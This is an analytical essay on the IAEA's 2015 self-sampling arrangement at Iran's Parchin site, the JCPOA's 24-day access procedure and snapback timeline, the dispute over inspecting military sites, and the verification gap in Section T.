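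According to Rauf in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, the IAEA's laboratory then replaces the labels with numbers that do not reveal where the swipes came from. It analyzes one set itself and sends two or three others to laboratories picked at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. The results must match before the agency reports a finding.

At Parchin, Iran and the IAEA changed the beginning of this chain by having Iran collect the samples itself. Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of safeguards, told reporters on September 21, 2015, that the procedure had 12 elements, including written instructions, equipment tests, training and an independent peer review. The agency also looked for weak points beforehand and would not proceed if it could not eliminate them. Varjoranta said in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta* (2015) that Iran had taken part in only one of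 the 12 elements.

The IAEA approved the sampling points, and Iranian technicians wiped them. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* reports that video and still cameras recorded the technicians and GPS equipment tracked their location. The draft called for IAEA containers and seals, but no inspector was in the hall, so Iranians must at least have put the swipes into their bags. The agency has not said who closed the seals. The samples were in Vienna by September 21.

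The IAEA's final assessment does not describe how the agency divided the samples among laboratories. Hibbs and Shea had expected three sets, with one for the IAEA, one for Iran, and one kept in reserve under both sides' seals. Iran's set would protect the country against planted evidence, and the reserve set would help settle any disagreement about the results.

A host that wanted to cheat would have had different opportunities at each step:

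| Step | How the host could interfere | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing points | Show the IAEA only new or freshly cleaned surfaces | The IAEA must approve the points, but relies on the host's photos and video |
| Going to the building | Take samples somewhere else | GPS tracking, continuous video and a later visit |
| Wiping | Miss the agreed spot, or barely touch it | Written procedure and more than one camera |
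| Bagging and sealing | Exchange a used swipe for a clean one | IAEA kits and seals, with the cameras still running |
| Transport | Open the bag on the way | Seals and the chain of custody |
| Analysis | Influence a laboratory | Coded labels and several laboratories |

The later steps are well protected and were much the same as in any other inspection, so most of the risk was at the start. Menendez had objected at the Senate hearing that a chain of custody "means nothing" if the host decides what goes into it, The Jewish Press reported. Rofer argued that it does not matter who holds the swipe as long as the IAEA plans the sampling and controls custody. She is right about who holds the swipe, but planning the sampling well requires knowing the room, and here the inspectors had to rely on pictures that Iran took.

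Varjoranta's count of the wiping as one element in 12 is a little misleading. Iranians also did the filming, according to Heinonen, the former head of safeguards who had visited Parchin in 2005. The rest of the procedure was there to protect what the wiping picked up.

### Was an inspector there?

Iran and the IAEA seemed to contradict each other about who had been in charge. On September 21, Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Iranian experts had taken the samples "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", according to The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*. The same day, Amano said in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that the process took place "under our responsibility and monitoring".

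These two statements are compatible. Amano acknowledged that the Iranian side had taken the swipe samples and did not claim that an inspector had stood next to them. The agency could monitor the work through cameras. Heinonen, who disliked the arrangement, also wrote in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* that Iran had taken the samples under the inspectors' direction but without them physically present.

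The statement by Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, is harder to reconcile with Amano's. According to Human Rights Voices' *Iran reiterates IAEA not involved in Parchin sampling*, Najafi told an Iranian news agency that Iran had not let any inspector into Parchin to take samples "or supervise our sampling". This is consistent with Amano's account if Najafi meant supervision on the spot, but if he meant that the IAEA had no control at all, one of them was wrong. The narrower meaning is more likely, since Najafi went on to say that no inspector may enter a military site and that "these are our red lines".

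The Western diplomats who had spoken to Reuters earlier that month were mistaken when they said that inspectors would be physically present, working in mixed teams with the Iranians. In the story, which the Lincoln Daily News carried, one of them called the arrangement a compromise that let Iran "save face".

Their mistake matters because the best-known defenses of the arrangement also assumed that inspectors would be present when Iran took the samples. Rauf thought Iranian sampling would be unusual but technically sound if done in the "direct line of sight" of inspectors, who would then seal the bags. Hibbs and Shea expected Iranian staff to work "under close observation by IAEA inspectors" at Parchin, and neither they nor Rauf had defended sampling without inspectors present.

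Rofer described how people who do not trust each other can authenticate pictures from a distance. Both sides go together to buy sealed memory cards at an ordinary shop and a small, distinctive object, such as a toy, at another. They load the cards into the cameras together and seal the cameras. The object has to appear in every photograph, which makes it very hard to substitute pictures from another day. The inspectors wait at the nearest point the host allows, perhaps with live video and location data, and check the seals when the cameras come back.

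The IAEA has not disclosed whether it did anything similar. Heinonen noted that press reports left it unclear whether inspectors watched a live feed or received files afterwards. An inspector watching live can ask for a wipe at a drain or crack they notice, while one reviewing a file can only reject the work or ask for more.

### Heinonen's objection about precedent

Heinonen said he knew of no other country under investigation for possible weapons work that had collected its own samples. His main concern was that the procedure would "likely become the standard" for other military and suspect sites in Iran.

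Amano answered that the arrangement was "technically sound and consistent with our long-established practices", according to Al Arabiya's *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says* (2015). Varjoranta added that the agency had worked this way with more than 40 member states. But neither named a state suspected of hiding weapons work. A state with nothing to hide has no reason to take poor swipe samples, so those cases provide little evidence of how well the procedure would work with a state that is hiding something.

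The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, looked for closer precedents and found little. Brazil restricted inspectors' view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant under a 2004 agreement, but let them see the pipes around the machines and gave them full access to the stations where uranium enters and leaves. South Africa filmed the destruction of its nuclear test shafts for the IAEA in 1993, but inspectors visited before and after. The 2015 arrangement was a step backwards from Iran's own practice between 2003 and 2005, when it let inspectors take samples in person at military sites, including in other parts of Parchin.

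Rauf offered a technical reason for Iran's demand. Inspectors travel between nuclear sites, and their clothes can carry particles from one country to another, which he said had happened in a few cases. Given the stakes, he thought Iran could reasonably want its own technicians to do the wiping. The risk of contamination is a stronger reason for inspectors not to handle the swipes than for keeping them out of the building, since clean overalls would reduce that risk.

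The White House instead defended the arrangement as "unique to the agency's investigation of Iran's historical activities". This is hard to reconcile with Amano's claim that it was established practice, but it is a better answer to Heinonen. Iran had not yet resumed applying the Additional Protocol, and a one-time bargain about Parchin could not limit the IAEA's rights under that protocol. Heinonen's argument was stronger politically than legally, because Najafi was already presenting the exclusion of inspectors from military sites as a principle, and Iran could cite Parchin the next time the IAEA asked to enter one.

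The practical argument for the arrangement was that without it there might have been no inspection. A US official who spoke to the AP thought little would be lost either way, because most of the weapons work at Parchin was done in 2003 and Iran had thoroughly cleaned the site since.

### What the visit and the samples revealed

Amano and Varjoranta went to Parchin on Sunday, September 20, after talks in Tehran with President Hassan Rouhani and other officials. They were the first people from the IAEA to enter the hall.

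The visit was less valuable because the technicians had already taken the samples, so the two men could not use what they saw to decide where to wipe. An inspector would want to look more closely at the odd features they noticed, such as the floor with an unusual cross-section. Hibbs and Shea had advised inspectors to ask Iran to remove any new surfaces so that they could sample underneath, and Rofer had suggested that paint chips or cores from the walls might reveal more than swipes. The final assessment does not mention sampling under new surfaces or taking chips or cores.

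In his essay dated ten days after the visit, Kelley, the skeptic about the explosives chamber, hoped the IAEA would report the size of the doors and whether the hall had an overhead crane, which workers would have needed to take the chamber apart. He also argued that the workers would have had to hide the foundation of the chamber's concrete block so well that Amano saw no trace of it. The IAEA did not publish its description of the strange floor until December. The floor may have been such a trace, but the agency did not say so, and it did not report on the crane or the doors.

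The samples undermined Iran's story of a chemical store. They also contained two particles of uranium, which the IAEA mentioned only in a footnote to the final assessment. The particles "appear to be chemically man-modified", meaning that someone had processed the uranium. The uranium was natural, so nobody had enriched it. The IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

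These results are some of the best evidence that the samples were authentic. If Iran had been able to substitute swipes freely, it would have had good reason to include traces of explosives, which would have supported its account, and to leave out processed uranium. But the samples contained no traces of explosives, and some contained processed uranium. The results do not exclude subtler cheating, such as wiping only the newest surfaces, but they make outright forgery unlikely.

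The samples are much weaker evidence of what happened in the hall. Natural uranium could have come from the neutron source test described in the Iranian documents that Israel released in 2018, from other work at the military complex, or from someone's clothes. The lack of explosive residue weakens Iran's account, but it doesn't support the IAEA's either, because a chamber for explosive tests might also leave residue. Before anyone took a sample, Rofer pointed out that a clean result could mean either that Iran had never done the experiments or that it had cleaned up well, and she saw "no way to distinguish between the two". Better custody would not have solved that problem. An inspector free to choose where to wipe might have found more particles, but the building would still have had new walls and a partly new roof.

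### The final assessment and the closing of the file

Amano sent the final assessment (GOV/2015/68) to the Board on December 2, 2015. The IAEA judged that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It also concluded that parts of the work had continued after the coordinated effort ended in 2003. The agency had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009 or that nuclear material had been diverted in connection with it.

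The finding on diversion does not rule out an experiment with a few grams of uranium, like the one suspected at Parchin, because so small an amount would not show up in Iran's uranium accounts. Member states had told the IAEA that the AMAD Plan, Iran's suspected weapons program, had kilograms of uranium metal available, though it had not used them. In 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms in the records of a laboratory in Iran. In 2014 the agency decided that both this discrepancy and the amount of any material the program might have had were within the normal uncertainty of such measurements.

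The Board's 35 members voted unanimously on December 15 to end the inquiry, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*. In their resolution, they noted that Iran and the IAEA had carried out the road-map on schedule and declared that this "closes the board's consideration of the matter", according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Closes Decade-Long Probe Of Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Board thus closed the file because the process was complete, though the question about the hall was still open. It also agreed to end its earlier resolutions on Iran once the agency had verified Iran's first steps under the nuclear deal. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the decision showed that the program was peaceful, which is not what the IAEA had concluded about the years before 2004.

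The Board's decision did not relieve the IAEA of its duty to check that Iran had declared all its nuclear material. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), published by the Washington think tank FDD, Heinonen argued that the agency would normally ask for an explanation and take new samples after an inconclusive result. The IAEA's next three reports did not indicate that it had done either. By then US officials had told the Wall Street Journal that the particles probably came from past weapons work. In *Revisiting Parchin* (2017), Albright, Burkhard and colleagues complained that the arrangement had failed to resolve the issue and had made it harder for the IAEA to go back.

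## How does the 24-day access procedure work?

Iran kept the IAEA out of the suspect hall at Parchin for more than 1,300 days after the agency first asked to see it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal, the JCPOA, wanted to settle later disputes like this within 24 days, but that period covered only the middle of the process. Iran had no deadline for answering the IAEA's first questions. If Iran still refused access on day 24, the deal's main remedy was to restore UN sanctions, which could take another 65 days.

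### The stage without a deadline

The procedure is in paragraphs 75 to 78 of the deal's Annex I. The annex is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal. The procedure started when the IAEA had a concern about a place Iran had not declared. The same steps applied to military sites, subject to the promise in paragraph 74 not to use requests to interfere with military activities.

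Under paragraph 75, the agency asks Iran for clarification, and under paragraph 76 it may then request access in writing. The visit's only permitted purpose is to verify that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity and nothing else inconsistent with the deal.

The 24 days start with that written request. Paragraph 75 has no time limit, so Iran could take weeks or months over its first answers. Hillel Fradkin and Lewis Libby, two critics of the deal, predicted in the Wall Street Journal in July 2015 that Iran would say it had to gather skilled people and equipment before it could reply. Owen Alterman quoted them in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* and agreed that Iran could delay for a while without clearly breaking the deal. He added that the parties had promised, in paragraph 28 of the main text, to carry out the deal in good faith. If Iran took ten years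 to reply, for example, it would break that promise.

The missing deadline was a weakness, but the IAEA had some control over this stage. It judged whether an explanation was good enough, and the text did not require it to keep waiting for a better one. It also chose when to raise its concern. Samore expected the agency and its member states to wait until construction of a secret plant was too advanced to hide, then ask about it before the plant began operating.

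### Fourteen days, seven days and three days

After the written request, Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on how to check the location. Iran can let the inspectors in or, under paragraph 77, propose "alternative means" of resolving the concern, which the IAEA must consider promptly but need not accept. The text gives no examples of these, but Iran might offer documents, samples from a neighboring building, or a procedure like the one at Parchin in 2015, when its own technicians took the samples.

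The process could run well past 24 days if Iran and the IAEA agree on an alternative. If they cannot agree on anything within 14 days, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, whose members are Iran, the six powers and the European Union. If they do agree on an alternative, the dispute goes there only if the IAEA still cannot verify what it needs to after they have tried it. The text does not limit how long the attempt may take, so if the agency accepted a slow alternative on day 13, it might wait months before it could turn to the Commission.

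The Commission normally meets every three months, but for an access dispute it must meet within three days of a request. Its consultation may last no more than seven days. The IAEA is not a member, and the members can invite an observer only by consensus, so on paper Iran could keep the agency from attending a meeting about an IAEA request for access.

Iran and the IAEA can still reach their own agreement during these seven days. If they don't, the Commission's members "advise on the necessary means to resolve the IAEA's concerns", and Iran has three more days to implement them.

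Analysts disagreed about how binding this advice was. Hibbs and Persbo thought the wording suggested that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do. Samore described it as a decision Iran must comply with. The text offers some support for both readings, because the paragraph that only lets the Commission "advise" also says that Iran "would implement the necessary means". The difference probably mattered little in practice, since either way a government dissatisfied with Iran's response could start the process of restoring sanctions.

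The words "necessary means" were a bigger limitation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* pointed out that the Commission did not have to recommend access. It could instead advise Iran to hand over records or allow sampling nearby. Even if everyone followed the procedure, 24 days could therefore pass without an inspector entering the building.

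### A request made on March 1

Suppose the IAEA finds Iran's explanations unsatisfactory and requests access on March 1. If each stage takes the maximum time allowed and nobody agrees to an extension, the dates are as follows.

| Stage | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA states its concern and Iran explains | None | Before March 1 |
| IAEA requests access in writing | | March 1 |
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree | 14 days | March 15 |
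| Joint Commission consults and advises | 7 days | March 22 |
| Iran carries out the necessary means | 3 days | March 25 |
| Joint Commission considers a complaint that Iran has refused | 15 days | April 9 |
| Foreign ministers, an Advisory Board or both consider it | 15 days | April 24 |
| Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | 5 days | April 29 |
| Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief | 30 days | May 29 |

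The stages after March 25 come from paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal's main text, which apply to any alleged breach. A party that thinks Iran is not meeting its commitments complains to the Joint Commission. If the Commission does not resolve the complaint, it can go to the foreign ministers. A three-person Advisory Board, with one member from each side and an independent third, can review the complaint alongside the ministers or in their place and give a non-binding opinion. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied after the Commission considers the opinion, it may stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or both.

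That notification starts snapback. Under Resolution 2231, the Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, rather than whether to impose sanctions. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the provisions of six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not prevent it. The government that complained can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved.

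In the example, the sanctions return at the end of May 29, 89 days after the request, and inspectors may still not have seen the site. Iran had said it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, so restoring them could also end the access procedure.

How much the threat of snapback would worry Iran depended partly on whether existing business contracts could continue. Alterman thought long-term deals signed before snapback could, so the threat would weaken as Iran signed more of them. Samore thought companies would not be punished for past business but would have to stop. The resolution's wording supports Samore's view, because it protects a contract only if carrying it out is consistent with the earlier resolutions too.

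### Why critics published other totals

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, put the real delay at 54 days. It added a 30-day dispute process to the 24 days, but left out the five days for the Advisory Board's opinion and the 30 days at the Security Council. It also counted the time for Iran's written explanations as part of the first 14 days, although that period begins only when the IAEA requests access.

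Samore reaches the same number in a different way. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute process, so a government could go directly to the Security Council on day 24 and restore sanctions 30 days later. This shortcut was open to challenge, though, because paragraph 37 says that a notification to the Council should describe the complaining party's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, and a government that had skipped the process would have had little effort to show.

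Alterman noted that a government could also skip the access procedure. Nothing in the deal explicitly required it to wait for an inspection before complaining that Iran was cheating at a site. Sanctions could then return after 65 days, or 30 if the government went straight to the Council.

Some critics thought any total was meaningless. A reader's letter in The Washington Times (2015) argued that Iran could stall inspections for months, or that they might never take place, because the preliminary stage had no fixed length. This is a better criticism than the arguments over 24 or 54 days, because each of those figures correctly described part of the process but left out the stage that Iran could most easily prolong.

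The later stages could also be extended, if everyone consented. In January 2020, Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process over Iran's breaches of the deal. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the first stage was extended nine days later, and then indefinitely on February 4. Iran could not have imposed this delay, because an extension requires consensus, but the case shows that governments did not always want to finish the process quickly.

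### Five votes out of eight

The Joint Commission makes most decisions by consensus, which gives every member, including Iran, a veto. But access disputes require only five votes in favor. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had exactly five, so they could prevail even if Russia, China and Iran all voted no.

The Western members had no vote to spare, however, because the rule required five votes in favor regardless of how many members attended. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, noted that Iran, Russia and China would need only one Western member to join them. Some critics of the deal feared that European governments would hesitate to act once their companies were doing business in Iran.

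When the United States left the deal in May 2018, seven members remained. A decision still required five votes, although four was now a majority. Without the American vote, Britain, France, Germany and the EU needed support from Russia or China, and Iran, Russia and China could together block a decision.

No public evidence suggests that the remaining members lowered the five-vote requirement. The Commission could modify its own procedures, but this requirement is written into the deal. Even if the members had treated it as procedural, they would have needed consensus to change it, and Iran had no reason to give up its new protection. The Commission's work was confidential, so a secret change is possible but very unlikely.

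In June 2020, the IAEA's Board voted on a resolution that Britain, France and Germany had drafted after Iran denied inspectors access to undeclared sites. Russia and China were the only Board members to vote against it, according to Responsible Statecraft (2020). If the same governments had voted the same way in the Joint Commission, and the EU had sided with those three, a request for access would have had four votes and failed. With the United States still a member, it would probably have passed.

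The United States also put its right to use snapback in doubt by leaving the deal. In 2020 it demanded the return of the old UN resolutions anyway. In a statement that Crisis Group quotes, the remaining parties replied that the United States "could not be considered as a participant State" and could not start the process.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

Before the deal, many American critics of Iran wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Bipartisan Policy Center explained this to mean that inspectors could visit any facility and Iran could not delay or deny access. For a while, the Obama administration appeared to promise the same thing. In April 2015, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz reportedly said that "we expect to have anywhere, anytime access".

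Three months later, Secretary of State John Kerry denied that the negotiators had ever discussed it and said that no such standard existed in arms control. Other officials told reporters that completely unrestricted inspections were possible only under military occupation. Hibbs and Persbo agreed, contrasting Iran with Iraq, where the IAEA had worked almost without restriction after the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq had lost.

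On July 14, the day of the deal, President Obama promised access "where necessary, when necessary". Chin and Lincy interpreted this as access within 24 days, if five of the parties agreed, for 15 years.

Kerry's position was more realistic than Moniz's, since Iran was a sovereign state negotiating over its own territory. But the point about military occupation does not explain why the limit was 24 days. A procedure with the same steps and a 10-day limit would also have depended on Iran's consent, and would have given Iran less time to clean up. To justify the longer period, Obama argued that a nuclear facility is hard to move and that nuclear material leaves traces. That argument is much more persuasive for an enrichment plant than for a test of conventional explosives.

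Supporters had a stronger argument when they compared the procedure with the older rules, which set no final deadline. The 24 hours in the Additional Protocol are only the notice that inspectors give a state that is willing to admit them, so they are not comparable to the 24 days. Under the deal, the IAEA could still request access on 24 hours' notice and use the 24-day procedure if Iran refused.

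### Three places where an inspection could fail

Alterman argued that the IAEA, Iran or the other powers could cause an inspection to fail, and examined how a government that wanted the inspection might press each of them.

Only the IAEA could start the procedure, and it could choose not to request access. Much therefore depended on its Director General. The Board appoints the Director General for four years by a two-thirds vote, and the wider membership must then approve the appointment. Yukiya Amano had a reputation for being close to the United States, but his term was due to end in November 2017 and the procedure would last much longer. Alterman suggested that governments could influence the agency through these appointments or through its budget. The United States paid more than a quarter of that budget in 2016, and the six powers together paid nearly half. Using the budget in this way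 would have been risky, because if a government threatened it to obtain an inspection, Iran could easily dismiss the inspectors' findings as bought.

Iran could delay its answers or refuse access. Alterman thought that if the threat of snapback did not persuade Iran to cooperate, the powers might have to offer it something new, such as concessions on its position in the Middle East, in return for access they had already negotiated.

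A government that wanted an inspection needed four more votes, which the other powers could refuse. The deal gave it no way to win them except ordinary diplomatic bargaining. The Bipartisan Policy Center worried that inspectors would avoid weak leads because any refusal would put the whole deal at stake: "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed".

Alterman was right that the voting rule was fragile, but the analysis focused on a possible split among the powers and did not consider that the United States might leave the agreement. The IAEA requested access to undeclared locations in the following years, so the fear that it would be too timid to ask did not come true.

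### A procedure that nobody seems to have used

The IAEA apparently made those requests without using the 24-day procedure. It made them under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. In 2020, EA WorldView reported, members of the Joint Commission praised an agreement giving the IAEA access to two suspect sites, but the IAEA and Iran had reached that agreement between themselves. No public record shows a formal request under paragraph 76 or a Commission vote on access.

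Two reasons probably explain why the 24-day procedure was never used. While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask for access without involving the governments on the Commission. After May 2018, it also could not count on five votes if Iran refused. Because the procedure was never used, nobody knows whether Iran would have kept to the 24-day limit.

The procedure's 15-year term began on January 16, 2016, when the main nuclear limits and the sanctions relief took effect, so it would have expired in January 2031. Snapback was due to end earlier, on October 18, 2025, ten years after the parties formally adopted the deal. For the last five years and three months, the procedure's deadline would still have applied, but its main penalty would no longer have been available. US officials said the six powers had agreed among themselves to extend snapback by five years through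 a new Council resolution, but according to Samore, Iran did not accept this.

The deal did not last long enough for the gap to matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback in August 2025, shortly before the snapback provision was due to expire.

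## Did the nuclear deal open military sites to inspectors?

Legally, the deal did open military sites to inspectors. The IAEA could ask about any undeclared location, including one on a military base, and the same 24-day procedure applied. But the deal never stated this outright. Iranian officials told their public that military sites were closed, while American officials told theirs that inspectors could reach any suspicious site. The IAEA did not ask to visit a military site in the first year and a half after the deal took effect, so nobody found out how Iran would respond.

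### The wording of paragraph 74

Under paragraph 74 of Annex I, requests for access must be made in good faith, respect Iran's sovereign rights and go no further than verification requires. They must not be "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities", and may be made only to resolve concerns about whether Iran is meeting its commitments under the deal or its other nonproliferation obligations.

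The words "aimed at" limit the purpose of a request, not its effects. The IAEA could properly ask to look for uranium in an explosives hall, even if the visit disrupted work at the base, but it could not ask to enter the same hall to find out about Iran's missiles. Paragraph 75 applies the procedure to "locations that have not been declared" and makes no exception for military ones, so the deal did not close Iran's bases to inspectors.

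The nuclear deal did not explicitly include or exempt military sites. The word "military" appears only once in the agreement, in a promise about the purpose of inspections, according to a Reuters analysis in The Himalayan Times, *US, Iran finesse inspections of military sites in nuclear deal* (2015). An Iranian minister could read that passage to parliament as a restriction on inspectors, while an American official could cite it as proof that the powers had considered military activities and still exempted no place.

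Iran had a better argument in paragraphs 77 and 78, which allowed the IAEA's concerns to be resolved without a visit. Iran had not promised in advance to open any particular base, but it had promised to resolve the concerns by some means.

### What each side told its public

On May 20, 2015, eight weeks before the deal, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said "we will not allow any inspections of military sites by foreigners", according to DW's *No talking to Iranian atomic scientists* (2015). Harvard's Belfer Center reported that President Hassan Rouhani then called Khamenei's word "rule for the administration".

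Three days after Khamenei's speech, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif and his deputy, Abbas Araghchi, answered questions in a closed session of parliament. A hostile member published what he said were their remarks, and *Khamenei's Nuclear Instructions* (Khalaji, 2015) compares these with the leader's speeches. Zarif reportedly said that the Additional Protocol covered military facilities but Iran would control the visits. Iranians would lead the inspectors "blindfolded until they get to the specific point" and cover whatever they did not want them to see. Araghchi reportedly said that the negotiators had been authorized to accept the Protocol since the start of the talks, which implied that Khamenei had approved it.

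The wording may be unreliable, because the member who leaked it wanted to embarrass the negotiators. But state television also quoted Araghchi as saying that Iran "has agreed to grant managed access to military sites", according to CBS News' *Negotiator*. Another member who had attended the session took this to mean collecting environmental samples "from the vicinity" of the sites, which would not require entry. The Foreign Ministry issued a denial the same day, according to Al-Monitor's *Has Iran already accepted inspections at military sites?* (2015). About a week later, Araghchi said that Iran had "not accepted" managed access and called Khamenei's ban "a very serious and decisive instruction", according to Critical Threats.

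On June 23, Iran's parliament passed a law banning inspectors from visiting military sites, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian lawmakers pass law banning inspections of military sites* (2015), and Khamenei again called such access a red line.

When the deal was done, President Obama announced that inspectors "will also be able to access any suspicious location", CBS News reported. US officials told Reuters that they believed these locations included military sites. One of them, when asked whether Washington expected Iran to honor requests for access, replied, "I hope so." A senior Iranian official said in Vienna that Iran had nothing to hide but would not allow others "to enter to our bedrooms to investigate".

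A week later Zarif told parliament that the negotiators had "fully achieved" the red line on military sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran can deny access to military sites, foreign minister says* (2015). Secretary of State John Kerry played this down, remarking that people often say things in public and that "things can evolve that are different". Ali Akbar Velayati, Khamenei's foreign policy adviser, went further than Zarif, saying that inspectors could not enter military sites under any circumstances, "irrespective of the different interpretations" the six powers might have (Uskowi on Iran, 2015). He repeated this on Al Jazeera on July 31 (The Jewish Press, 2015).

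Zarif's claim was misleading but just about defensible, since Iran had not promised entry to any named base. Velayati's claim was not defensible, because Iran would break the deal if it refused both a visit and every adequate alternative, whatever he thought of the other side's interpretation. Obama overstated inspectors' access, because the procedure could end in sanctions without anyone entering the site.

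### Constructive ambiguity

The deal's access rules are a fairly mild case of what diplomats call constructive ambiguity, wording deliberately left open so that each side can accept it and explain it differently at home. The rules are clear about which places the IAEA may ask to visit but vague about whether Iran must let it in. The greater difference was in how politicians described the rules.

The vagueness probably helped the negotiators finish. CBS News reported that military access was one of the hardest issues and that they settled it only near the end. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, admired the result and told Reuters that it "almost inevitably means inspections but without saying so". Iran could accept the procedure without making Khamenei publicly withdraw a ban he had announced twice in five weeks. Rouhani's government, which faced powerful conservative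 opponents, could also present the deal as a victory.

Nobody had prepared the Iranian public, or the Revolutionary Guards, for an actual visit. Khalaji noticed this problem before the deal was signed. If Khamenei made concessions in private that he would not acknowledge in public, he could avoid responsibility for the outcome. The first request to enter a military base would then have forced him to choose between his public position and the deal. The deal's American opponents could also quote Iranian statements meant for a domestic audience.

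A text can name military bases and still give Iran weeks of warning, so the powers might have obtained clearer wording even if inspections without notice "simply wasn't in the cards", as Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator with Iran, said. The leaked remarks suggest that Iran's negotiators accepted controlled visits to military facilities when there was a specific suspicion. By July, after Khamenei's speeches and the new law, they probably could not accept a sentence saying so. An explicit clause might have been easier to get before May 20, but there is no evidence that the powers tried for one.

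The negotiators could have made other parts of the deal clearer without mentioning the military. For example, they could have defined "necessary means" or required Iran to report equipment useful for weapons research. The lack of such a reporting requirement caused a dispute within two years.

### Section T and its missing inspection method

Section T of the deal's Annex I has one paragraph, 82, in which Iran promises not to do four kinds of work that could help it design a nuclear bomb. In a White House briefing on the day of the deal, officials presented these bans as an addition to the framework that negotiators had announced in Lausanne that April. The bans quite closely match the work that the IAEA and Israel alleged Iran had done in the past, at Parchin and elsewhere.

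| Banned work | Exception possible? | Related allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | No | Modeling that the IAEA concluded Iran had done |
| Multi-point detonation systems suitable for a nuclear device | Yes | The test of a hemispherical charge at "Marivan" |
| High-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines suitable for developing one | Yes | Equipment in the hall called Taleghan 2 |
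| Neutron sources driven by explosives | No | The 2003 test in Taleghan 1 |

For the two middle items in paragraph 82, the Joint Commission may approve non-nuclear uses, "subject to monitoring". The paragraph does not specify who would do the monitoring and contains no other provision for checking Iran's compliance.

Section T is much less specific than neighboring sections. Under paragraph 80, Iran has to declare every location and machine it uses to make certain centrifuge parts and let the IAEA monitor the machines continuously. Under paragraph 81, it must give the IAEA access to check its research on separating uranium isotopes. Section T doesn't require Iran to list its high-speed cameras or explosives laboratories, so inspectors have no baseline for noticing that something is missing or new.

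This matters especially for military sites, because a country would probably do such work at an explosives range or weapons laboratory. Much of it needs no nuclear material, so environmental sampling for uranium would find nothing in, for example, an office where engineers run simulations. Hibbs and Persbo warned in 2015 that the IAEA was less likely to detect weapons work of this kind.

Section T also has no expiry date. The White House promoted this in *All the Q&A*, its answers to common questions about the deal. But the 24-day access procedure was to last only 15 years. From 2031, Iran would still have been barred from simulating a bomb, while the IAEA would have lost the only procedure designed for asking about activities that broke the deal but involved no nuclear material.

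### The dispute over the IAEA's mandate

In September 2017, Reuters asked IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano whether the agency had the means to verify Section T. "Our tools are limited," he answered, according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). He said Iran had agreed in other sections to submit declarations, put activities under safeguards or ensure access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. He hoped the parties would discuss the section in the Joint Commission, and thought that even a clearer definition of the banned technology would help.

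Russia argued that the IAEA had no authority over Section T because the section does not mention the agency. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed. *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, a Brookings commentary by a supporter of the deal, argued that the general access rules already covered Section T, so the IAEA could demand to visit a site if it had indications of banned work there.

The text supports the Western reading. The procedure in paragraphs 75 to 78 covers "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", which plainly include breaches of Section T. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council also asked the Director General to verify Iran's "nuclear-related commitments" for as long as they lasted, and Section T is in the annex on nuclear-related measures. Russia's argument works only against routine verification, because Section T does not oblige Iran to make regular declarations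 or receive regular visits. This is the gap Amano described.

The Brookings commentary claimed a further advantage for Section T. Since Iran had no accepted use for the listed items without the Joint Commission's approval, any sign of them would prove a serious breach, without any need to argue about Iran's intentions. That is true of neutron sources driven by explosives, but less convincing for cameras and detonation systems, which Section T bans only if they are "suitable" for a nuclear device. Flash X-ray machines are also useful for research on conventional explosives, and Iran could argue that a particular machine did not meet the definition. Amano's request for clearer terms suggests that he saw the same problem.

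### Nikki Haley's visit to Vienna

By then, the argument over military sites was already public again. In late July 2017 the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration was pushing for inspections of Iranian military sites to test the deal, a report that the Middle East Institute summarized. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, arranged to meet Amano in Vienna in August.

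Zarif objected to Haley's visit before she arrived. In a letter to Amano dated August 19, he called it an attempt by a government hostile to the deal to pressure the agency and damage its independence. He also warned the IAEA not to share information about Iran with her beyond what it published in its regular reports. The first complaint had some force, since the visit's announced purpose was to "press" the IAEA, though member states routinely lobby the agency and Zarif was also pressuring it.

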